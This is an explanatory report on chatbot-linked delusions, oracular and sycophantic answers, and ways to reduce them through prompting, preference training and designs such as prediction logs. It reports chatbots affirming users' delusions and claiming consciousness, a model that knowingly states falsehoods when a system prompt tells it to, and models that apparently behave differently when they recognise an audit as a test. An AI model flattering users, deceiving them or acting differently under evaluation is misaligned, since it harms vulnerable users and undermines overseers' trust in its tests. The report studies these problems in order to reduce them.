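A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when evidence contradicts it. Psychiatrists don't usually apply the term to beliefs common in a person's religion or culture, such as trust in a prayer or a birth chart. Since 2025, researchers have studied people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. These delusions were often about the chatbot itself.

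The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human checkers' majority view 78% of the time.

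All 19 people discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes with a chatbot. Six performed rituals, and four claimed supernatural powers. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

The chatbots took an active part, attributing great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implying that they themselves had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. They sometimes dismissed or explained away evidence against the user's beliefs, as secondary explanations do for an oracle. A fortune-teller's client may hear such an excuse once a month, whereas some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months.

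Conversations tended to continue longer after a chatbot claimed to be conscious. Such claims may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to elicit them. Moore and colleagues also left out chat histories that showed no signs of delusion, so they can't say how many people have similar conversations and come to no harm.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website. The people affected submitted 95 of the reports, and relatives, friends or partners submitted the other 90. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, although pairs of clinicians agreed only moderately on which reports contained them.

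| Feature of the 102 reports with delusions | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Chatbot supported the belief | 50 |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 47 |
| Religious theme | 18 |
| Mystical theme involving technology | 17 |

Only five of the 185 reports gave religion or spirituality as a reason for using the chatbot, far fewer than gave companionship, creative work or leisure, or emotional support. The spiritual themes therefore seem to have developed mostly in conversations that began for other reasons, and there is little sign that delusions usually start with a religious question. But the survey didn't ask everyone about every detail, so some religious uses may be missing.

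The boundary between delusion and unusual belief isn't always clear. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online communities devoted to "spiralism", the idea that a digital awakening is under way. Their members share beliefs that would worry a psychiatrist if one isolated person held them, but they may have jobs and friends and not be ill.

### What nobody knows about cause and frequency

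A chatbot could cause a delusion, strengthen one that has already begun, or be what someone turns to while becoming ill. Several facts make the first two credible. Chatbots supported the belief in about half of the reports with delusions, and in 45% of all 185 reports, the writer or the clinicians who read the account suggested that it described a first episode of mental illness. In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

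Each of these facts has another possible explanation. People in the early stages of psychosis or mania may sleep less and use a chatbot all night, and may also lead it into strange subjects. Chatbot use was growing in 2025, which alone would produce more cases. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Moore and colleagues recruited some people through the Human Line Project too, so the same person could appear in both.

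Neither study can show how common such delusions are, since both rely on people who came forward. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes a shortage of systematic clinical records on people who believe that a chatbot is conscious and godlike. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. The review doesn't rely on volunteers, but it counts only people whose chatbot use a psychiatrist happened to record.

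Isolated cases are hard to interpret because ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week. Suppose, for illustration, that two in every 10,000 people develop a first psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. That would include about 180,000 ChatGPT users, many of whom would have told the chatbot about their beliefs. If chatbots increased that number by a tenth, they would cause 18,000 additional cases a year, but a collection of 185 reports would look much the same with or without the increase. To detect it, researchers would have to follow large groups of similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, starting before any of them become ill, and record who does.

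## Training and prompting models to answer less like oracles

Researchers don't yet know how often chatbots' answers to personal questions do serious harm, but they have begun testing ways to change them. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce what they call oracular responses, which give the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. A non-oracular response offers information or practical help and leaves the judgment to the user.

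Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been unhappy at work for a year, has enough savings for six months and must give two months' notice. She asks, "Should I leave my job this spring?" An oracle-like answer might be, "Yes. You've given this job a fair chance, and your savings will give you time to find something better. Hand in your notice at the end of March."

An answer less like an oracle's might be: "If you resign at the end of March, you'll leave at the end of May, and your savings will last until about the end of November. You could also start applying now and resign once you have an offer. What has made the past year so hard, and would a different job change it?"

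The non-oracular answer is at least as specific as the oracular one. It includes more details she can check, such as the dates, and leaves her to weigh her unhappiness against the risk of running out of money. It can still influence her decision, because the chatbot chose which options to mention.

When a chatbot gives a verdict, users can also credit it later for being right or excuse it for being wrong. If the woman makes her own decision and regrets it, she has no failed advice to explain away. But a non-oracular answer may not be enough when the question calls for a forecast. If she asks whether her former partner will call by Friday, the chatbot could avoid sounding like an oracle by listing reasons why he might or might not, but that wouldn't tell her that the chatbot has no way of knowing. She also couldn't catch it in a mistake, because it never committed to an answer.

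### How to recognise an oracular answer

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each answer as oracular or not, using written definitions and examples. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.64 and 0.66 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.72 between the annotators. The yes-or-no label simplifies a matter of degree, and the researchers set a high threshold to avoid overcounting.

By this measure, GPT-5.5 gave more oracular answers than any other model tested on the same questions, whether or not the user had asked for a verdict. On recent questions, the large commercial models were generally more oracular than small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

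### Telling the model what the user wants

The simplest intervention was to add a description of the user's goal to each question. Cheng and colleagues tried this on three commercial and four open-weight models.

| Goal added to the question | Effect on oracular answers |
|---|---|
| Self-discovery: the user wants to work the matter out alone | Consistently fewer |
| Learning: the user wants lasting understanding and skill | Slightly fewer in most models |
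| Fast answer: the user wants a reply as quickly and directly as possible | More |

The main test used 903 questions whose original answers were all oracular. Selecting questions this way can exaggerate an improvement, because some answers would not be oracular on a second attempt anyway. But the same pattern appeared in another 600 questions, sampled regardless of whether the original answer was oracular.

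Each model was also asked to choose one of the three goals itself before replying. The commercial models chose "fast answer" for 47% to 58% of the questions, and the open-weight models for 0% to 8%. This may help explain why the commercial models give more verdicts.

Many users might not share that assumption. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, only six leaned towards having an AI tell them what to do about personal questions, while 22 leaned towards getting help to reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. They had just seen an analysis of their habits, which may have influenced their answers. Preferences may also depend on the question, since someone who wants a quick answer about dinner may want a long discussion about a divorce.

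Cheng and colleagues tried a vaguer instruction, telling models to infer the user's three most plausible long-term goals before replying, but it did not significantly reduce oracular answers. The instruction apparently has to specify the goal. Users can add a sentence about self-discovery to their own questions, but those who want a verdict have no reason to do so.

### Training on pairs of answers

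Direct preference optimisation changes the model itself, so it works without an added instruction. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark one of each pair as better. They then train the model to make the better answer more likely and the other less likely. The method doesn't need the separate reward model that developers use in ordinary training on human ratings.

For each pair, the method measures how much the odds of the better answer over the worse one have grown since training began. If *m* is the natural logarithm of that growth, training adjusts the model to increase 1/(1 + e^(−β*m*)), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. With the β of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, *m* must be about 22 for the expression to reach 0.9, which means that the odds have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

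Such a large change requires only a small change to each fragment, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. If both answers are 200 fragments long, training only has to make each fragment about 6% more likely in the better answer and about 5% less likely in the worse one. Training of this kind can therefore change what a model tends to say through many small changes in wording.

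Gemini made the pairs by writing less oracular answers to 6,821 questions that had originally received oracular ones. Cheng and colleagues trained the four open-weight models on these pairs, which reduced oracular answers about as much as prompting did. The training worked better on some models than on others. A later comparison used only cases in which the training had replaced an oracular answer with a non-oracular one. Of the 1,980 cases that people judged, 724 came from Llama-3.1-8B and only 166 from Qwen3-8B.

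Gemini both wrote the better answers and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce what Gemini grades as a non-oracular answer. The human annotators' agreement with Gemini makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

### What people prefer to read

Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people ten questions each, with an answer from the original model and a less oracular one from the retrained model. People who simply chose the answer they preferred picked the less oracular one 46% of the time, significantly less than half. People told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation picked it 53.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

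These people judged answers to other people's questions. Someone deciding whether to end her own marriage might want a verdict more than they did, or might resent it more.

A reward model gave the lowest scores to the models whose use of oracular answers had fallen most. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored as less immediately helpful.

Ordinary training on human ratings could therefore undo the improvement. If raters choose the oracular answer 54% of the time, its advantage under the formula used for agreeable replies is ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. With a penalty of 0.1, fully successful training would multiply the odds of an oracular answer by about 5, so a model that gave such answers half the time would then give them 83% of the time.

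Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether less oracular answers changed users' behaviour. A user who gets a list of options might think harder about the decision, type "just tell me", or ask another chatbot.

### Training Claude to keep its position

Anthropic worked on a related problem, Claude's tendency to give way to users who ask for relationship advice. Its researchers looked for the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic replies, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write synthetic relationship conversations for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

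Anthropic tested the resulting models on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The new model had to continue each conversation from partway through, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Across all personal guidance conversations, Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, were both sycophantic less often.

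The synthetic conversations may have caused the improvement, but Anthropic changed many other things between the two versions and did not report results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those conversations. The test may also favour new models because it is made up of conversations in which older models failed. A new model that was just as sycophantic, but in different situations, would score better on it.

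This kind of training applies to the part of the loop where users' hopes shape the answer. But a model shouldn't always keep its position. Suppose a chatbot predicts that a user's former partner will call by Friday. If she objects on Thursday because she dislikes the forecast, she has given the chatbot no reason to change it. If she reports on Saturday that no call came, the chatbot has a reason to change its answer, but a model that learned only to resist pushback might defend the failed forecast.

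### Newer versions of Claude

Developers publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it. The results in the cards for later versions of Claude are mixed. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model performed about as well as earlier versions on prompts about users' wellbeing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent versions. It more often complied when a system prompt, the standing instructions from an app's owner, told it to state something it knew to be false and it judged the harm to be low. The owner of a fortune-telling app could easily give such an instruction, and a model might well judge a cheerful love forecast harmless. Progress against flattery in ordinary chats may therefore not carry over to apps whose owners want confident predictions.

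In late September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's user wellbeing results as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, from exceeding instructions to misleading users, so a better overall score doesn't show that a model gives better answers about divorce.

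Models may also behave differently in an audit than in real conversations. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis linked a choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

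### Why contradicting users is not enough

A chatbot can disagree with its user and still act as an oracle. If it tells the woman with the job question that she is being impulsive and must stay, it isn't flattering her, but it is still making the decision for her.

In the three-week trial, people sent oracle-style messages to the challenging chatbot about as often as to the sycophantic one. Gemini rated both chatbots' answers as more oracular than the balanced chatbot's. People in the challenging group made more requests for evaluation as the trial went on, perhaps because their chatbot so often passed judgment. This last result is tentative because the overall trend in oracle-style messages did not differ between the groups.

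An answer the user doesn't want may even seem more trustworthy, since people who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to find it the most objective. But an answer that automatically opposes the user's opinion depends on that opinion as much as one that automatically supports it. In the 2-4-6 puzzle, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guess.

A better aim is for the chatbot to give the same answer whichever outcome the user hopes for, and to leave open what only she can decide. The woman's notice period, for example, is the same whether or not she wants to quit. Developers could test this by giving a model the same facts twice, once from someone eager to leave and once from someone eager to stay, and comparing the replies.

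### Clarifying questions

People can become less careful with a chatbot's answer when it asks them questions first, even though the questions make it seem less like an oracle. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, using everyday choices such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the others got it straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

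| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions increased acceptance of flawed recommendations about as much as of correct ones, so they did not make people better at telling the two apart. People who had answered questions also felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

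Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just stated, whereas the other group got options chosen at random. But people were more likely to miss a mistake in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock without help, then recommend a suitable one that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one. People identified such mistakes 23% of the time, compared with 37% for mistakes in other parts.

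These were shopping and travel decisions, whose stated requirements are easier to check than anything in a birth-chart reading. If the effect carries over to chart readings, a chatbot that first asks how a relationship ended would give an answer that seems more fitting but is no more accurate. The user's replies would also help the model guess well.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is more optimistic. People who used its assistant, which was trained to ask for clarification, answered fewer questions, wrote longer replies and got better results. The paper argues that questions can let users make decisions that the assistant would otherwise make for them, and might encourage people to examine what they want. That is plausible for a question about the decision itself, such as "What would make you want to stay?", but less so when a chatbot asks for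 the user's hour of birth and then still delivers the verdict.

Users may also ignore the questions. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chats, only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions when they came with longer answers. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they needed to reply to get a relevant answer.

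Questions after an answer may encourage more scrutiny. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. After a prediction about someone's love life, the question might be "What do you know about him that doesn't fit this?"

### Saying how uncertain the answer is

Stated uncertainty affects how much users rely on an answer before they know its outcome. Cheng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models tended not to express uncertainty and that this increased people's reliance on them. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", could reduce reliance. Neither result concerns fortune-telling, where users may not want to hear about uncertainty.

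Expressing uncertainty can also sustain belief, because a wrong answer then counts less against the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot says there is a 60% chance that the former partner will call. If a good forecaster's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time and a worthless forecaster's come true 50% of the time, a miss multiplies the odds that the chatbot is a good forecaster by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). If the chatbot had instead claimed to be right 95% of the time, a miss would multiply those odds by 0.1 (0.05/0.5). After ten hits and ten misses at 60%, a user who was 95% sure at the start that the chatbot was a good forecaster would still be about 93% sure.

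Her belief falls slowly because a 60% forecast is a weak claim. The slow decline is harmless if she treats the forecast as barely better than a coin toss, but it helps sustain the loop if she remembers the hits as proof of insight and excuses the misses because the chatbot "only said 60%".

A more useful statement would explain why the answer is uncertain. "I have no information about what he is thinking, and a birth chart can't supply it" gives her a reason to doubt every such forecast, whereas "I'm 60% sure" implies that the chatbot has some evidence. Newer models aren't always more likely to decline to answer when they lack information. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

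### Disclaimers and refusals

A label such as "for entertainment only" is meant to stop people from acting on a reading. But because it appears on every reading, it doesn't help the user decide which claims to doubt. She can also use it to excuse a failed forecast as only for fun, yet may still be impressed when a forecast comes true.

Research on other warnings suggests that a disclaimer would help only partly, if at all. Knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect the simulated users or, apparently, the Chinese interviewees. A disclaimer beside the forecast, naming what the chatbot can't know, would probably work better than a general one at the bottom of the screen.

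Declining to give a reading intervenes earlier in the loop, because the user gets no answer that could seem fitting or come true by luck. Anthropic describes a user who wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer, while Mythos Preview declined and explained that it didn't have enough information. A model could give the same explanation when a user asks how a former partner feels.

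But a refusal may send the user elsewhere. People on Xiaohongshu already switch models after a disappointing reading and choose words that get past the platform's filters. Users would probably respond in similar ways to a chatbot that refused whenever someone mentioned tarot. Such a chatbot would also turn away people who use the cards to think about their lives without expecting a forecast.

A chatbot could instead refuse only the part of a request it can't fulfill. It could explain that the Tower card traditionally stands for sudden upheaval, ask what the user makes of that, and say plainly that the card contains no information about Friday's phone call. She could still get a forecast from another app, but she would have heard the reason to doubt it before she knew whether it came true.

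## Making wrong answers visible to the user

A chat history preserves the wording of a prediction but usually not whether it came true. A woman who wanted to know how often a chatbot had been wrong about her love life would have to scroll back through months of conversations, find every forecast and remember what happened next. Few people would do this, and in the worked example on belief, forgetting half the misses was enough to sustain belief in a worthless oracle. Several designs could show her the misses. Researchers have tested some of them, mostly on factual questions, while the others are supported only by inference.

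| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Telling people whether each answer was right | Tested on science and logic questions |
| A prediction log with excuses fixed beforehand | Inferred from the tests of feedback |
| Several answers side by side | Tested on 19 people, with no clear effect |
| A visible contradiction within one answer | Tested on factual questions |
| A flag on a question the user has already asked | Inferred |
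| Earlier answers kept in view after a revision | Inferred |
| A statement that the model can't know why it was wrong | Inferred |
| A report on how someone uses chatbots | Tested for people's reactions, not their later behaviour |

### Learning the right answer

The best evidence on feedback comes from a randomised experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one part, 203 students discussed five questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with an AI model, having already answered each question and rated their confidence. In the first four conversations, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. About half the students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95% sure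 of.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Gave up their correct answer, with feedback | Gave up their correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Most students who were told that the model's first four answers were wrong resisted a fifth wrong answer, but seeing four wrong answers did not protect students who got no feedback. Feedback also made the model more persuasive when its early answers were right. Two thirds of the students who were told that its first four answers were correct then gave up a correct answer of their own when the model disagreed, so a short run of confirmed correct answers can leave people worse off.

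Feedback protected unsure students less. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 61% of them switched to the model's answer even after seeing it make four mistakes in a row.

Another 217 students saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer. Among those who knew that the model had been wrong every time, 6% followed the message, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation. Users might therefore judge a chatbot's forecasts better if they copy out only the claim, without the text around it.

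These students learned the right answer within minutes. According to the paper, such feedback in ordinary life often comes late, depends on many other causes or never comes. A prediction log can make sure that the user compares the forecast with what happened, though it can't make the outcome arrive sooner.

### A log for one prediction

Lin and colleagues suggest adding a journal to fortune-telling chatbots so that users can record their thoughts next to each prediction, but they did not test the idea. Some of the predictions in their collection would be easy to log, such as one that a man would "definitely reach out to me between 1 and 2 p.m." Vaguer predictions would take more work, because the user would have to write down beforehand what would count as correct. For example, DeepSeek told one user that a lost ring was near a source of water, and the ring turned up in the kitchen sink,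 but that description could also have covered the bathroom or the washing machine.

For the forecast that her former partner will contact her by Friday, the woman might write the following on Monday.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | He will contact me by midnight on Friday |
| What counts | A call or message that he starts, but not a reply to mine or a "like" |
| Chatbot's probability | 80% |
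| My own guess before the reading | 30% |
| Base rate | 10%, because he got in touch in 2 of the last 20 weeks |
| What cancels the entry | I contact him first, or my phone is out of use for more than a day |
| Checked today | Birth date and hour, against my birth certificate |

The base rate is how often the event happens anyway. If he had been calling in four weeks out of five, a correct 80% forecast that he would call would be no evidence of insight. Her own guess belongs in the log because people can misremember what they used to believe, as some of Forer's students did.

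The cancelling conditions apply whether or not he calls. If she texts him on Wednesday and he rings on Thursday, she can't count his call as a hit. If she thinks of a new excuse on Saturday, such as "blocked energy", she can add it to the list for future predictions, but this prediction still counts as a miss. Checking the birth hour on Monday rules out the most reasonable excuse in advance.

She can score the entry using the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

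| Forecast | Score if he contacts her | Score if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Her own guess, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Base rate, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A single score is weak evidence, so she should average the scores over many entries. The chatbot's forecasts have given her useful information only if their average score is lower than the base rate's. A chatbot can't get a good score by always answering 50%. If the event happens 10% of the time, that answer will score 0.25, while the base rate will average 0.09. The same comparison would have shown the weakness of the forecasts about traffic tickets, which could be right nine times out of ten and still do worse than predicting "no ticket" every day.

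Many chatbots give no probability, in which case she would have to choose a number for the wording before Friday, perhaps 95% for "definitely". She should also keep separate scores for separate subjects, so that good recipes don't raise the score for love forecasts. Some people already make this distinction informally. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about.

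Filling in a log takes effort, which might be useful in itself. Cheng and colleagues propose adding friction to chatbots, meaning small obstacles that slow the user down. They cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. But every student in the feedback experiment had committed to an answer before talking to the model, and many still gave up a correct one. Writing down one's own view doesn't seem to be enough unless the outcome is also known. The effort may also put off the people who would benefit most.

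### How many predictions it takes

Suppose the woman wants to know whether a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time or is only guessing, and so right half the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot has this skill by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5), so one of each multiplies them by 0.84. If the chatbot is guessing, she can expect about as many correct answers as wrong ones, and 17 of each multiply the odds by 0.84 to the power of 17, or about 0.05. Starting from even odds, she therefore needs about 34 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the chatbot having this skill. If it is right 70% of the time, she needs about 36 on average to reach 20 to 1 in its favour.

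A few striking correct answers fall far short of this. Three in a row multiply the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a sceptic's belief from 5% to 13%. A chatbot that is guessing gets its first three answers right one time in eight.

Someone who asks one dated question a month would need almost three years to collect 34 results. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, so the results would come from several different models. Most users will never have enough results of their own to detect a modest skill or rule it out.

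Bold forecasts are much easier to test. Say a man calls in only 10% of weeks, and the chatbot gives an 80% chance that he will call this week. Such forecasts fail 20% of the time if they are as good as they sound, but 90% of the time if the chatbot has no insight. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds that the forecasts are as good as they sound by 0.22 (0.2/0.9). Starting from even odds, two misses make it about 20 to 1 against. A believer could still claim that the chatbot is "right more often than not", and testing that would again take dozens of predictions.

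Pooling predictions across users would solve the problem of having too few cases. An app could log every dated prediction as it makes it, ask each user what happened and publish the results next to the base rates. Thirty-four users with one prediction each would supply as many cases as one user does in three years. Publishing all the results would also counteract the extra visibility that, according to Lin and colleagues, social media feeds give to readings that seem accurate. But the app would have to publish how many users never replied. If everyone with a correct prediction answers and only half of the others do, predictions made by coin toss will appear to be right 67% of the time.

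### Showing that the answers vary

Showing a user several answers to the same question at once can reveal that a chatbot's answers conflict. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether showing ten answers at once would make people trust a model less. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, read GPT-4's answers to one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how an engineer could balance work and life, or a logic puzzle. Each participant saw one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted.

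The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily have missed one. In the interviews, the effect of seeing more answers seemed to depend on the question. A participant who saw GPT-4 give different solutions to the logic puzzle concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Only four people received the question about work and life. One noticed that the advice conflicted, but another trusted it more because ten answers always included something to approve of.

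Fortune-telling is closer to the advice question than to the puzzle. Ten readings will almost certainly include a favourable one, so a user shown all ten could find it without asking again. A tally such as "4 of 10 readings predicted that he will call" would make it harder to pick a favourite. But people might take this to mean a 40% chance of a call, when it measures only how often the model gave that answer.

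In an experiment on contradictions within a single answer, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half.

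People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the other wrong answers that came with explanations 83% of the time. Contradictions therefore seem to help people reject wrong answers, but most people accepted them anyway. The comparison is imperfect because only three questions had contradictions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A flag on repeated questions would show contradictions to people who weren't looking for them. When the woman asks about her former partner again, the app could display the message "You asked this on Monday and Tuesday. The answers were no and yes, and you have added no new facts." Xiaohongshu users who ran their own repeated trials often took such conflicts as a reason to disbelieve. The app could also count only Monday's answer in her log, so that she can't choose between the answers after reading them.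 It would have to recognise reworded questions and detect when the facts have changed, such as when he has sent her a birthday card.

If a prediction fails and the chatbot replaces "by Friday" with "when he is ready", the app could keep the original prediction directly above the new one, with its date and the word "missed". Otherwise users may keep trusting the chatbot, since people in an earlier experiment continued to find a chatbot credible when it corrected its own mistake. The reminder has to be on the same screen, because many users would probably ignore a record they had to click to see. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the source links that came with some of the answers.

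### Admitting that the cause is unknown

People also have trouble working out why a model was wrong. In the first feedback experiment, students who had interacted with a consistently wrong model knew it was often mistaken. The researchers had told the model to argue for wrong answers, but the students rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a 7-point scale).

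Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. Kim and colleagues note that a model's explanation usually gives reasons for the answer but doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Explanations can also lead users to stop asking questions too early. People said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time when it added an explanation. Similarly, if the chatbot fluently explained why Friday's call never came, the woman might not ask how it could have known about the call at all.

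A better reply on Saturday would be: "I said he would contact you by Friday, and he didn't. I had no information about his plans, so I had no basis for the forecast and can't tell you what went wrong." If the chatbot had miscalculated her birth chart, it could mention that too, because she can check it against a calendar. The admission must also affect the next answer. If the chatbot admits each miss and then gives another confident forecast, the admissions serve only as more modest excuses.

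### Showing people how they use chatbots

People can badly misjudge how they use chatbots. The 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues ranked the roles in which they used AI, such as decision-maker or editor, before seeing any analysis. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. Guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers.

People were more likely to overlook oracle roles than other roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, they left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. Across the group, "decision-maker" was the most common role in the chat histories but only third in people's own rankings. "Deliberator", in which the chatbot sets out different perspectives without judging, was second in the rankings but second to last in the histories. Some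 of the mismatch may be due to Gemini's labelling errors or to people understanding the roles differently.

Cheng and colleagues then showed each person a report with charts of their habits over time, examples from their own messages, and plain labels such as "Tell me what to think or do". Nearly everyone accepted the report as accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One had known they used AI a lot, "but not 66% of the time!" Of the 52, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to.

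The researchers asked people for one change they would make, and 19 said they would cut their oracle-style use. Most of the 19 wanted to rely more on their own judgment, and three wanted to word their requests differently. Seven other people wanted to use AI more. The question invited people to name a change, there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure what anyone did later. Many people who intend to use their phones less don't manage it, so these intentions are weak evidence that the report changes behaviour.

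The report also counted requests for verdicts but not how many of the verdicts were wrong. Someone could learn that two thirds of her personal questions were oracle-style and still believe the answers were excellent. To weaken that belief, the report would have to list the dated predictions and whether each came true.

### Questions and users that a record can't reach

A user can't use a log to score a chatbot's answer about whether she ought to leave her partner or whether she felt her grandmother's presence in the room. She can log the factual parts of a decision, such as "If I resign in March, I'll have another job by September", but how much security matters to her is not a prediction. A log full of job predictions might even lead her to trust the chatbot on related questions of value without good reason.

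A user who sees a wrong answer may also switch to another model instead of doubting the practice of asking chatbots such questions. If she tries five chatbots that are all guessing, there is a 49% chance that at least one will get its first three yes-or-no answers right. She may then settle on that one and forget the rest. Her log should therefore cover every model she uses, so that the wrong answers from the four she abandoned still count against the practice.

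Companies have little reason to build any of this if it makes people come back less often. None of these studies measured lost engagement. The nearest evidence is that readers slightly preferred oracular answers to less oracular ones. An outside tool would not need the companies' help. Cheng and colleagues built one that works on chat histories users download from ChatGPT or Claude. It sends the text to Google's Gemini for labelling, which some people won't want for their most private questions. A similar tool could pick out every prediction with a date and prompt the user to record what happened.
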